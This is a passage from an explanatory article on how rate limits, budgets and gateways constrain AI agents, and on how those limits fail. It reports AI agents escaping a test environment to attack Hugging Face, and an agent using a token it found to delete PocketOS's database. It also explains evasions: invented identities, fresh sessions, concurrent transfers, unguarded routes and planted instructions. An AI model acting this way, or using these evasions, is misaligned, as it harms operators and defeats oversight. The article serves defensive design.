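| Date | Actions | Average per minute over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 2.6 |
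| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 0.8 |

The agents were nearly seven times as active on 11 July as on the day before. The daily figures may hide sharper bursts. If all the actions on 11 July had fallen within eight hours, for example, the rate would have been 16 a minute, and a limit of ten a minute would have blocked many of them. But the agents could have finished the same work under that limit in just under 13 hours, a delay of less than five hours.

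A limit at Hugging Face would also have covered only part of this activity. On the first day, the agents were mostly getting out of OpenAI's test environment, according to noze's timeline. Several hundred agents took part in the attack, so the combined figures don't show how fast any one agent worked.

Most of the actions failed, according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face said that such agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. Lorica adds that the agents switched to another channel when blocked, and returned to earlier leads until they could combine several ordinary weaknesses.

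Returning to earlier leads can save an enormous number of attempts. Suppose an intruder has to get past three defences in turn, with a 1% chance per attempt at each. An intruder who keeps the ground already gained needs 100 attempts for each defence on average, or 300 in all. At 2.7 a minute, this takes less than two hours. If every failure sent the intruder back to the beginning, the average would be:

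1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ = 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,100 attempts

Cutting the pace to a tenth would stretch the two hours to about 19 hours. Making the intruder start again after each failure would multiply the time by more than 3,000, to more than eight months at the original pace. The chances here are invented, but the comparison suggests why a rate limit works better alongside measures that undo an intruder's progress, such as replacing stolen credentials.

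The agents at Hugging Face apparently chose not to do some of the damage they might have done. Fortune quotes an observer of the attack who noted that every destructive request the agent made to the cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an operation without carrying it out. A rate limit might have delayed the agent during the thousands of failed attempts that came first, but once those were over, it could have carried out one of these operations for real with a single request, if it had permission.

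## Whether the agent can obtain a fresh allowance

The several hundred agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged about 160 actions an hour in total. A limit of twenty an hour for each agent would have allowed thousands, so the group could have kept up that pace. A single limit of twenty an hour shared by all the agents would have prevented it.

To apply either limit, the gateway has to keep its count by, for example, agent name, key, account, or the resource the agent is acting on. If it counts by name or key, an agent that can get another name or key can also get another allowance.

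### One allowance for each identity

A token bucket allows one identity at most b + rT actions in a period of length T. If the gateway keeps a separate bucket for each identity, and one party controls n identities, the maximum becomes:

actions in time T ≤ n(b + rT)

Using more identities also shortens the wait. A party that divides A actions evenly among n identities must wait at least (A/n − b)/r, and has no wait once n reaches A/b. The table uses the earlier settings, a burst b of 20 actions and a refill rate r of 20 an hour.

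| Identities | Actions within moments | Actions in a day | Shortest time for 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 500 | 49 hours |
| 10 | 200 | 5,000 | 4 hours |
| 50 | 1,000 | 25,000 | None |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 500,000 | None |

An operator who halves the allowance gains nothing if the attacker can double the number of identities. Total caps have the same weakness. Velida's proposed cap of twenty tool calls applies to one conversation, so anyone who can open a second conversation gets another twenty.

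A per-identity limit is therefore a barrier only if new identities are scarce. Slowing their creation helps less than one might expect. If an agent starts with one identity and gains another every hour, it can take up to 6,480 actions in the first day and 24,480 in the first two days. With a single identity, it could take at most 500 and 980 over the same periods.

### Who writes the name on the request

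An identity isn't scarce if the agent can make it up. In Malhotra's example, an agent that fills in its own name on each request can use up the allowance for "Sachin", call itself "Sachin two", and get a new allowance. He proposes that infrastructure outside the agent supply the name.

In his design, each agent session runs beside a proxy and sends every outgoing call through it. The proxy holds the real credentials and attaches an identity it already has to each call, so the agent never states who it is. When the agent starts a job on the Kubernetes cluster, the cluster labels the job with the same identity, and any job started by that job inherits the label. If the limit counts by this label, an agent that launches fifty child jobs to delete workloads would still draw on one allowance, and the proxy wouldn't need to follow each job.

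Renaming would not reset the neighbouring team's delete cap, because the webhook counts by namespace and not by caller.

The stamp deals with identities that an agent invents, but an agent can also find an existing one. The agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file, and a service that counts requests by token would have given it that token's allowance. Keeping credentials in the proxy prevents this only if nobody has left other credentials where the agent can read them.

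Malhotra's proxy can also attach an ID for each session, which helps staff see which of several simultaneous sessions is misbehaving. A rate limit based only on this ID would be weak if the agent can open new sessions freely, because each one would get a fresh allowance.

### Subagents and parallel sessions

Agents often divide a task among subagents. Suppose a research agent may make 100 paid calls and starts five subagents. If each subagent gets its own limit of 100, the six agents can make 600 calls in total. If each subagent then starts five more on the same terms, the total rises to 31 agents and 3,100 calls.

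*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that infrastructure set and track the ceilings from the start of a session, and that delegation from one agent to another can lower them but not raise them. The tracking has to cover the whole session, because five subagents with separate ceilings of 99 could still make 495 calls.

To prevent this, *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires that all agents together use no more than the whole system's budget. The coordinator can divide the budget equally, by the expected difficulty of each part, or according to what the subagents request. It typically holds back 10–15% for unexpected use. If it reserves 10 of the 100 calls and divides the rest equally, each of the five subagents gets 18.

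*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a tree of agents of any size stays within its top-level budget if each agent's own use plus the budgets it hands out fits within that agent's budget. Each agent can therefore be checked separately. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, applies the same idea to money by also charging everything a subagent spends to its parent's budget.

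A parent therefore has to move part of its budget to a subagent instead of copying it. If two subagents lose contact with each other and both may use the one unassigned call that remains, the total can exceed the limit. Zhu and Wang (2026) prove in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that no design can keep a shared unit of budget available to every disconnected part of the system without this risk. The operator has to assign the units beforehand or make a subagent wait until it can reach the common counter.

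The total stays at 100 calls whether the subagents share a pool or each get a fixed portion. With a shared pool, a busy subagent can use calls that the others don't need, but a runaway subagent can use up every call before the others finish. Fixed portions limit how much a runaway subagent can use, but they leave some calls unused. *Agent Contracts* combines the two by returning a finished subagent's unused calls to the pool.

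Separate allowances make more sense for sessions that belong to different people. If fifty employees each run an agent, one person's heavy use shouldn't stop everyone else's work. But an instruction planted in a document that all fifty agents read could hijack them all, and the attacker would then have fifty allowances. The company also needs a limit on the total, set high enough for an ordinary busy day.

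### The Sybil attack

A company can add up its agents' actions because it knows which agents are its own, but a public website usually can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, and *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed why it is hard to prevent.

If no trusted authority vouches for newcomers, a service can tell that two of them are distinct only by setting a task that one participant couldn't do alone. It might require each newcomer to solve a puzzle within a minute, and make the puzzle easy enough for the slowest phone it wants to admit. A server a thousand times as fast could solve a thousand puzzles in that minute and pass as a thousand newcomers. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can present ρ identities.

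This ceiling holds only if the service tests everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer to pass any number of tests. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If q members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who has obtained q identities can use them to vouch for any number of others.

Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination. The authority can be implicit. For example, a service that sets a limit for each internet address relies on the organisations that allocate addresses. If they changed how they allocate them, the service's limits could become weaker even though nobody there had altered them.

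The result applies to services open to strangers, where the attacker is often an agent run by someone other than the operator. It doesn't count against Malhotra's design, because a company can act as the authority for its own agents.

### About 670 exchanges per account

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes a large case of this kind. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a common and legitimate technique. But Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using it to copy Claude's abilities in breach of its terms. Anthropic says they made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

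The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each (16,000,000/24,000). Anthropic doesn't say how long this took. If it took a month, the average account made about 22 exchanges a day, which would be unremarkable for somebody who uses Claude at work.

A limit on each account would do little here. Under the token bucket from earlier, whose settings are illustrative and not Anthropic's, one account would need about 91 years to make 16 million exchanges, but 24,000 accounts splitting them equally could finish in just over 32 hours.

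The accounts were not all used equally heavily, however. Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and says they came through "hundreds" of accounts. Even 999 accounts would have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. A limit on each account might have hampered that campaign, or at least required more accounts.

Banning an account ends its allowance permanently, but Anthropic says that a new account replaces each one it bans. Commercial services that resell access run these networks of accounts, and one of them managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed requests used for copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect.

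Anthropic made these findings about its competitors and uses them to argue for restrictions on chip exports. It says it identified each company with high confidence from request metadata, internet addresses and other evidence, but it hasn't published the data outsiders would need to check the totals. The argument about limits depends only on whether many accounts, each with modest use, belonged to a few parties, not on which companies were responsible.

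### Registrations on Moltbook

Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found a way into its database and counted about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that registration had no rate limit, so anyone could have created millions of agents with a simple program.

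Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, had his own agent register accounts on Moltbook, but reports of the result differ. *Inside Moltbook* (eWeek, 2026) gives 500,000 accounts, citing his post on X. The next day, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him as saying that he could register a million in minutes. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) then reported that he had directed the agent to register 1 million. The safer figure is 500,000, though all of these figures come from Nagli, and Wiz's account doesn't include one for his test.

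His registrations may also distort the average. If he registered 500,000 of the 1.5 million agents, the other owners averaged about 59 each, or about 29 if he registered a million.

Moltbook had a rule of one agent per human, but researchers who tested the site found the rule trivial to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*. The site couldn't tell who was behind an agent, so the rule had little effect, and any limit on posts per agent would have had the same problem.

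### Making new identities scarce

The most direct remedy is to check the identity of whoever operates an agent. Fingerprints or face scans can show that a human account belongs to a distinct person, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that these checks don't work for agents, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) instead ties each agent to a verified legal entity, using a cryptographic proof that can show the check took place without revealing the documents used. A service could then count actions by operator, however many agents each one runs.

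Someone still has to check that each person gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but that in practice this check must be done manually or in person. This is slow and expensive for a large service, which must also revoke stolen identities. *Toward Web 4.0* points out another risk, that everyone would depend on one registrar.

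Identity checks also take some privacy from honest users. Moltbook's exposed database contained the email addresses of agents' owners, and a similar leak of passports would do much more harm. People who have good reason to stay anonymous, or who lack the right documents, may be unable to use the service.

Charging a fee for each account avoids the need to collect documents, but the fee has to be high enough to deter the attacker. At $10 an account, 24,000 accounts would cost $240,000, or 1.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. An AI company could easily afford that, while $10 might put off a student. Fees work better against spam, because each account earns the sender very little.

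An attacker may also pay less per identity than the service intends. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, analyse defences that require a resource, such as a phone number, which several identities can share. If each resource costs K and supports up to m identities, and each identity has a further cost of c, then g identities cost:

K × (g/m, rounded up) + g × c

If a phone number costs $1 and can verify five accounts, an attacker who wants 100 accounts needs only 20 numbers, which cost $20 instead of the $100 for one number per account. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates based on one number per account overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

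Raising the price of the resource then costs honest users more per account than it costs the attacker. If a phone number goes from $1 to $2, an honest person with one account pays a dollar more, while an attacker who uses the number for five accounts pays only 20 cents more per account. Maleki and colleagues recommend limiting how many identities can share the resource, which raises the attacker's cost without changing the price for someone with a single account. This limit can still exclude people who share a phone with their family.

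A refundable deposit costs honest users less than a fee, since they eventually get it back. But an attacker also gets the deposit back if the service never identifies their accounts, and an account that makes 22 exchanges a day gives the service little reason to investigate.

Some services give newcomers a smaller allowance until they build a record. If new accounts get one action an hour instead of twenty, an attacker needs twenty times as many accounts to act at the same pace. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that contribute to a shared knowledge base, but concedes that it may not be enough. Creating an agent costs almost nothing, so thousands of newcomers with minimal influence can together outweigh established members.

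### Counting by resource instead of by caller

A service can enforce a limit without identifying the caller by attaching the limit to what it protects. For example, NIST's cap of 100 consecutive failed logins applies to the account under attack, so a thousand attackers share the same 100 guesses and can't get more by using new names.

When a limit applies to each target separately, the total number of actions allowed is the limit multiplied by the number of targets. If each of a company's 10,000 customers may receive at most one automated email a day, no customer is flooded, but a hijacked agent can still send all of them a false price in one day. The company also needs a limit on the total number of emails its mail system sends.

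*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the idea to payments in markets where anyone can register an agent. Agents extend each other a limited amount of trust, and a payment can go ahead only along a chain of agents with enough unused trust between them. In one example, honest agents have extended two links, worth 10 units each, to a dishonest agent that controls four false identities. Every payment from an honest agent to the dishonest agent or its false identities must use one of those two links, so the honest agents can never have more than 20 units at risk. The dishonest agent cannot raise this limit by creating more identities, however much they trust each other.

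Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype using Ethereum transaction data and artificial workloads. With up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit, and approving a common payment cost about $0.04–$0.21. The system still depends on a set of agents that everyone trusts from the start, which is consistent with Douceur's result. A new provider has to pay a fee to get its first link from one of these agents.

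When all callers share a limit, an attacker can use up the allowance and leave none for anyone else. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that someone with many agents could exhaust a service's storage or bandwidth. In AgentValve, a dishonest buyer could pay honest agents and then leave bad reviews, which permanently uses up the trust along the chain. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by capping the length of the chain. If a chain can have at most five links, every dollar the buyer pays to honest agents can destroy at most four dollars' worth of trust between them.

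An operator can also reserve part of a shared allowance for callers it has verified. During an attack, those callers could keep working while everyone else competed for the remainder. Honest newcomers would have the most trouble getting through, because the operator couldn't tell them from the attacker's accounts.

Counting by resource would not have helped Anthropic much against the copying, because the resource was Claude itself and a limit on its total use would have restricted every paying customer. Anthropic instead looks for coordinated activity across accounts. It has also strengthened verification for the types of account that fraudsters exploited most, which are educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, so students, researchers and small companies face the extra checks.

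## Whether the limit is counted and enforced correctly

An agent that can't obtain a second allowance may still exceed its first if nothing outside the agent enforces the limit, or if the software that enforces it miscounts.

### A limit written in the prompt

The easiest way to limit an agent is to put the limit in its instructions, for example "send no more than twenty emails an hour". The model then has to keep count by itself. If it loses count or ignores the instruction, nothing blocks the twenty-first email.

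Malhotra's team relies on written instructions for some things. Its agent for investigating failed tests once opened dozens of investigations into a single infrastructure fault. The team told it to look for a shared cause first, and when the pattern recurred, it opened fewer redundant investigations. Malhotra says instructions like this work about 80% of the time. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure, and this instruction gave advice on how to work rather than a numerical limit, so a written rate limit might do better or worse.

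A success rate of 80% is good enough when a failure only wastes effort. But if the sentence about emails worked in 80% of sessions, a company running 50 sessions a day would have ten with no working limit. An attacker could also make failure more likely by planting a message that says the limit no longer applies.

Malhotra's proxy enforces the hard limits. Like the delete cap, it counts actions regardless of the agent's reasons. It rejects requests over the limit with a 403, the web's standard code for "forbidden". Malhotra still uses text to explain why an action is risky and what the agent should do instead, which a bare refusal doesn't convey.

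Moving the limit to a proxy or gateway means relying on ordinary software to enforce it instead of relying on the model to obey it. That software can also contain errors.

### Rules about earlier actions

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language in which companies can write limits for a gateway to enforce. It extends Cedar, an AWS language for permissions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a Cedar rule can require transfers to be below $1,000 but can't limit them to three in five minutes.

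Dogwood adds conditions on the agent's history. The enforcing software keeps a log of tool calls and their outcomes, including the values the agent passed to each tool. When a new request arrives, the software checks the condition against the log and passes the result to Cedar as an extra fact about the request. Cedar then makes the decision.

Four operators cover the common conditions:

- *formerly* checks whether a matching event happened within a given period.
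- *count_within* gives the number of matching events in the period.
- *count_distinct_within* gives the number of different values among them.
- *sum_within* adds up a value, such as the amount of each transfer.

If an agent sends four emails to each of five addresses, a count of emails gives 20, but a count of distinct addresses gives 5. A limit on distinct addresses would let the agent carry on a long correspondence with each customer while restricting how many customers it could mislead.

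AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rate limit that forbids a transfer if the session's log for the past five minutes contains more than three transfer requests, including the present one. A separate rule has to permit transfers, because the gateway refuses anything that no rule permits. Together, the two rules allow three transfers in any five minutes and refuse the fourth. At that pace, an agent could still make about 864 transfers a day.

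The limit counts only requests that the gateway has authorised, while refused requests go into the log as errors. If refusals counted, an agent that retries every minute would always have more than three recent requests on record and would never get another transfer through.

A condition can cover at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. A rule that allows 20 payments can't be a total cap as defined earlier, because the allowance returns within a day.

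### Three transfers at once

AWS's announcement of Dogwood, as InfoQ recounts it, includes an example of a limit that looks correct but fails. A company wants to keep an agent's transfers within $5,000. The agent sends three $2,000 transfers almost simultaneously, and the gateway checks all three before any has gone through, so each passes and the total reaches $6,000.

The company could write the limit in two ways, which differ by only one word in the policy. A rule on responses adds up the transfers that have completed, while a rule on requests adds up those the agent has asked for, including the current one.

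| Transfer | Completed so far | Rule on responses | Requested so far | Rule on requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Refuse |

The rule on responses lets $6,000 through. It would work if the agent waited for each transfer to finish, so a developer who tested it with one transfer at a time would find nothing wrong.

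The excess can be much larger than $1,000. If a transfer takes three seconds to complete and the agent sends ten a second, it can send 30 before the first response arrives. At $2,000 each, those transfers total $60,000, despite a $5,000 limit.

Counting requests can also block transfers that should be allowed. If the bank rejects the first two transfers because of a mistyped account number, their $4,000 still counts toward the limit, and the gateway refuses the third even though no money has moved. A better system would set aside the amount when the agent makes the request and release it if the transfer fails.

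Some rules have to check responses rather than requests. In one of AWS's examples, each approval covers one transfer, so the rule permits a transfer only if none has completed since the last approval. If the rule checked requests, it would count the transfer under review, and the gateway would refuse it. But when the rule checks responses, an agent can send two transfers together after one approval, and both go through because neither has completed when the gateway checks the other. AWS advises developers to let an action finish before starting one that depends on it. A hijacked agent can ignore that advice, so the service that makes the payment should mark the approval as used before it moves any money.

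### Rules that count the wrong thing

A rule can also fail without any unusual timing. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a guide to using Dogwood on AWS's platform for agents, describes an imaginary agent that trades for a bank's clients and may trade at most $60,000 in a session. A table in the guide shows the gateway refusing a $30,000 trade because the agent has already traded $37,000.

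The printed rule wouldn't do this. It adds up a cost field from the agent's requests for market prices, not from its trades, so trading doesn't change the total.

Even with the field corrected, the guide's limit could fail because it is written as a permission to trade while the total is below $60,000. Dogwood allows a request if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. Another rule in the guide permits any trade below $25,000, so if a company installed both rules, its agent could keep making $20,000 trades after reaching $60,000. The rate limit and the budget in AWS's documentation avoid both mistakes because they count the transfers themselves and are prohibitions, which override any permission.

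Mistakes like these are harder to find in Dogwood than in Cedar. AWS has tools that can prove what a set of Cedar rules allows, but InfoQ reports that these tools don't work on conditions about an agent's history. A company can test such a rule in a mode that only logs its decisions, but someone must remember to switch on enforcement afterwards.

AWS has since previewed Greenlight, a service that may help. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), it flags conflicting rules and shows which recorded tool calls a proposed change would block. A company that replayed a day on which its agent traded $67,000 would soon notice that the $60,000 limit had blocked nothing.

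### What a session covers

Dogwood's limits on AWS's platform apply within a "policy session", a series of requests that carry the same session ID. The platform combines this ID with the user's identity, so two users who send the same ID still have separate sessions. Each new session starts with an empty history, so an agent that opens one for every transfer never reaches the limit of three.

The caller supplies the session ID, and AWS warns in its documentation that the rate limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". As with the identities described earlier, a program outside the agent has to assign the ID, and the agent must not be able to open new sessions.

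AWS's documentation says a request without an ID fails, but its guide with the trading agent says the platform generates an ID. If the guide is right, an agent could get an empty history by leaving the ID out, so a company should test this before relying on the limit.

Changing the rules also resets the count. When a company adds or updates a rule of this kind, the platform ends every active session, and the agents have to start new ones. A company that tightened its limit because an agent was behaving oddly would also give that agent a fresh allowance.

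The gateway checks only one request at a time in each session, which stops two requests from both using the last place in an allowance. AWS therefore recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible. But narrower sessions mean more sessions, each with its own allowance.

The gateway has another kind of limit that a new session doesn't reset. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes per-second or per-minute ceilings for each user on requests, tokens and the time connections stay open. A company could use them to control pace and a Dogwood rule to control the amount transferred in a day, provided it also controls the session IDs.

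Companies can use Dogwood through AWS's platform or download the language for free. InfoQ reports that AWS intends the free interpreter, the program that evaluates the rules, for exploring and testing, not for production. A production system built around Dogwood needs trustworthy timestamps, proof of where each event came from, and durable storage for the log. If the log loses an hour of transfers, even a correct rule will undercount.

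### Sixty-three budget overruns

Spending limits fail in practice as well as in constructed examples. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and April 2026 in which AI agents overran their budgets. The incidents come from public reports on GitHub, where many developers publish code and discuss faults, and involve 21 software projects for building or running agents. Each project's repository had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

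Khan searched these projects for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. These were the 63 incidents, 28 cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged a gap in its budget controls, 14 requests for such controls and 5 borderline cases. The largest loss, reported by a single user, was about $2,150.

The table gives the causes across all 110 reports, since Khan doesn't count them separately for the 63 incidents.

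| Cause | Reports | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying | 27 | 12 |
| The software doesn't show costs properly | 22 | 9 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
| Storage multiplies usage | 13 | 5 |
| The software has no working overall budget | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to subagents multiplies spending | 11 | 6 |
| The software silently drops settings meant for the model provider | 6 | 3 |
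| Images and other media inflate usage | 6 | 2 |

The order is only a rough guide. When a second person sorted the reports independently, agreement on the causes was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The catalogue shows that overruns recur in projects with different developers, but it can't show how common they are because Khan searched for failures. Khan then looked at 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found likely cases in 12, though only one person classified those.

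A limit on the number of calls suits the first cause, because an agent that keeps retrying makes many calls. It does little when individual calls become more expensive. In one report, a single call used up to two million tokens. A spending cap would fit better, but it depends on accurate cost data, which was missing or wrong in the second-largest group.

Khan also tested five existing controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. All five let the agent exceed the cap in each of 30 runs. Three limited the agent's steps or turns, not its spending. In a related test with a smaller cap, controls of this type let spending reach almost 14 times the cap. The other two tracked money but checked it only after each call had returned, too late to stop the call that broke the cap.

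### A budget that a program can't copy

Khan's own remedy checks the budget before each call. It estimates the most the call could cost and either sets that amount aside or, if the budget is too small, refuses the call. Once the provider reports the actual cost, the program returns the difference to the budget. In the two-cent test, spending never exceeded the cap.

The estimate has to be high enough to cover the call's actual cost. A Python version with a cruder estimate overspent even though it checked the budget first. But a high estimate leaves money unused, and Khan's default sets aside four to six times the actual cost. If an agent has $10 and the program sets aside $5 for each $1 call, the program refuses the seventh call because only $4 remains.

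Checking the balance before each call is also not enough when several subagents share a budget. Suppose $10 remains and two subagents each want to make a call that costs $8. Both read the balance before either changes it, so both make the call. Each then subtracts $8 from $10 and records a balance of $2, so the record shows $8 spent when the actual total is $16.

The usual solution is a lock, which makes the second subagent wait until the first has finished reading and updating the balance. Khan is concerned that programmers forget to use one. The remedy is a library for Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The budget is a value that the program can't copy. Spending from it uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one, and dividing it between subagents uses up the original. The compiler rejects any program that spends the same budget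 twice, so that program never runs.

In Khan's test of shared budgets, a Python counter without a lock exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Three correctly written versions, including a Python counter with a lock, never did. For a single agent, four lines of Python worked as well as the library. The Rust version's advantage is therefore that it protects against a programmer's mistake; it doesn't enforce the cap more strictly than correct Python code.

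The compiler guarantees only that the program's bookkeeping doesn't duplicate the budget. The cap depends on the estimate being high enough and on the provider reporting its charges accurately. The cap doesn't hold for reasoning models that bill for hidden text beyond the program's output limit. Khan doesn't prove that the compiled program preserves the guarantee, although no test showed a violation.

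The library would have been of limited use in the catalogued cases. None of the 21 projects uses Rust, and Khan estimates that the new type of budget could have prevented at most about 12 of the 110 problems at their source. In the others, the cap would have limited the cost, but any correct counter would have done the same.

### The conditions for correct enforcement

A gateway needs to count each action before letting it proceed, and to check and update the count in one indivisible, or atomic, step. A lock inside one program makes the step atomic only within that program. If a company runs three copies of its gateway, and each keeps its own count of twenty emails an hour, the agent can send sixty. The copies have to share a counter or divide the twenty between them, as subagents with a common budget do, and a copy that can't reach the shared counter has to refuse the email.

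The count also has to cover every path to the resource. A gateway limits only the requests that pass through it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database called the cloud provider directly with a token it had found, so a limit in a gateway elsewhere would not have counted the call. On AWS's platform, rules based on an agent's history don't apply to requests between a gateway and an agent in a different AWS account or region. If a request passes through a company's own systems, those systems have to forward a token that links the request to the session.

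AWS's Strands Box, an isolated environment for running agents, closes more of these paths. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) explains that the operating system confines the agent, while four checkpoints handle its shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic, and all write to the same log. In AWS's example, an agent may post to the messaging service Slack three times in ten minutes, and a fourth attempt gets a 403 error that names the rule. If each checkpoint kept its own log, the agent might be able to post three more times by switching from a tool to a Python script.

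Strands Box has an exception for files that the owner gives the agent directly. The agent can read and change these without going through a checkpoint, so a limit of ten file changes an hour wouldn't apply to them. The owner has to keep a file out of this exception for the limit to cover it.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the counter, the log or the rules. If the log is an ordinary file on a machine where the agent can run commands, the agent can delete it. The agent also must not hold credentials that would let it bypass the gateway. Strands Box gives the agent only a placeholder for each key its owner configures, and the network checkpoint substitutes the real key as the request leaves. If the agent copies the placeholder and finds another route out, the placeholder won't work there.

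These protections add code, which can have its own faults. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the design, concedes that Strands Box has more code to trust than simpler ways of isolating an agent, and that a bug could let an agent bypass the rules. An operator can find some of these faults by sending 21 emails at once, spread across every route the agent has, and checking that only 20 arrive.

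## Whether anyone acts in the time a limit buys

If that test goes well, 20 emails arrive and the gateway refuses the twenty-first. An hour later, it will let 20 more through. A refilling limit gives a company time to stop a misbehaving agent, but that time helps only if someone notices the problem and someone can switch the agent off.

### Damage until the agent stops

The earlier formula for losses from false payments works for any harm that accumulates. If each harmful action does at most h of damage, and D is the agent's response time, from its first harmful action until someone or something stops it, then:

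damage ≤ h × (b + rD)

The table again uses a burst of 20 and a refill of 20 an hour. The last column shows an agent with no rate limit that works as fast as the one that deleted 200 workloads in 90 seconds.

| Response time | Most actions under the limit | Actions without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 20 | 200 |
| 15 minutes | 25 | 2,000 |
| 4 hours | 100 | 32,000 |
| 60 hours | 1,220 | 480,000 |

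An engineer who stops an agent within 15 minutes has done well and, with the limit, saves 175 of 200 workloads, but without the limit that response comes far too late.

The best way to reduce the damage depends on how quickly the company responds. If it responds in 15 minutes, 20 of the 25 actions come from the burst, so halving the burst prevents ten actions and halving the refill rate prevents three. If nobody responds for a 60-hour weekend, halving the burst still prevents ten, but halving the refill rate prevents 600. Paying for someone on call who can stop the agent within an hour prevents 1,180.

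A company that can't staff the weekend could pause the refill whenever nobody is on duty. The agent would then have at most 20 actions between Friday evening and Monday morning. Legitimate weekend work would also end after 20 actions, so this suits payments better than it suits a service that customers use on Sundays.

The formula assumes that stopping the agent stops everything it started. Revoking a key blocks any later call that uses it, but a job the agent has already launched may have its own credentials and keep running.

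### Alarms for permitted actions

A company can respond only if it knows something is wrong, and a rate limit may not reveal this, because an agent that stays within its allowance never triggers a refusal. Malhotra therefore pairs limits with what he calls tripwires, which let the agent act but record each action and alert someone when the total looks abnormal.

His team discovered through a tripwire that its test agent was opening dozens of investigations into a single fault. The tripwire counted the investigations opened each hour, and when the count rose well above its usual level one morning, the system paged the engineer on duty. Each investigation was reasonable by itself, because a job had failed and somebody needed to know why, so someone reviewing them one at a time would probably have approved them all.

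The duplicate investigations wasted some effort but did no lasting harm, so finding out about them afterwards was enough. Malhotra recommends tripwires for low-stakes actions like these. A tripwire on database deletions would have alerted PocketOS only after its database was deleted.

Counting calls can also fail to reveal a theft. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that once a planted instruction has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The volume may give the theft away if the agent does this a thousand times, but not if it does so once.

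An alarm can sound only if its threshold is below the rate limit. Under the token bucket above, an agent can take at most 40 actions in any hour, so an alarm set at 50 an hour will never sound. An alarm set at 15 an hour can, but an agent that takes 14 an hour avoids it and still takes 336 actions a day. A second alarm set at 100 a day would catch that agent in its eighth hour. To avoid both alarms, an agent would have to average no more than about four actions an hour. An attacker who knows the thresholds can stay below them, so adding alarms that count over longer periods reduces the damage an attacker can do unnoticed but doesn't eliminate it.

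Response time also includes any delay in getting the logs. Anthropic runs its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the user's other files. This isolation also stops a company's security software from seeing inside. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. If a company retrieved its logs once an hour, an agent under the token bucket could take up to 40 actions before anyone could see the first.

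### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Malhotra adds that a detector nobody sees is useless. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had several such detectors on 1 August 2012. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. Shortly before 1 August, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code. When the new type of order reached the eighth server, it started the old code, which kept sending orders without checking whether the customer's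 order had been filled.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. That is almost 1,500 trades a second, with an average loss of about $115 per trade.

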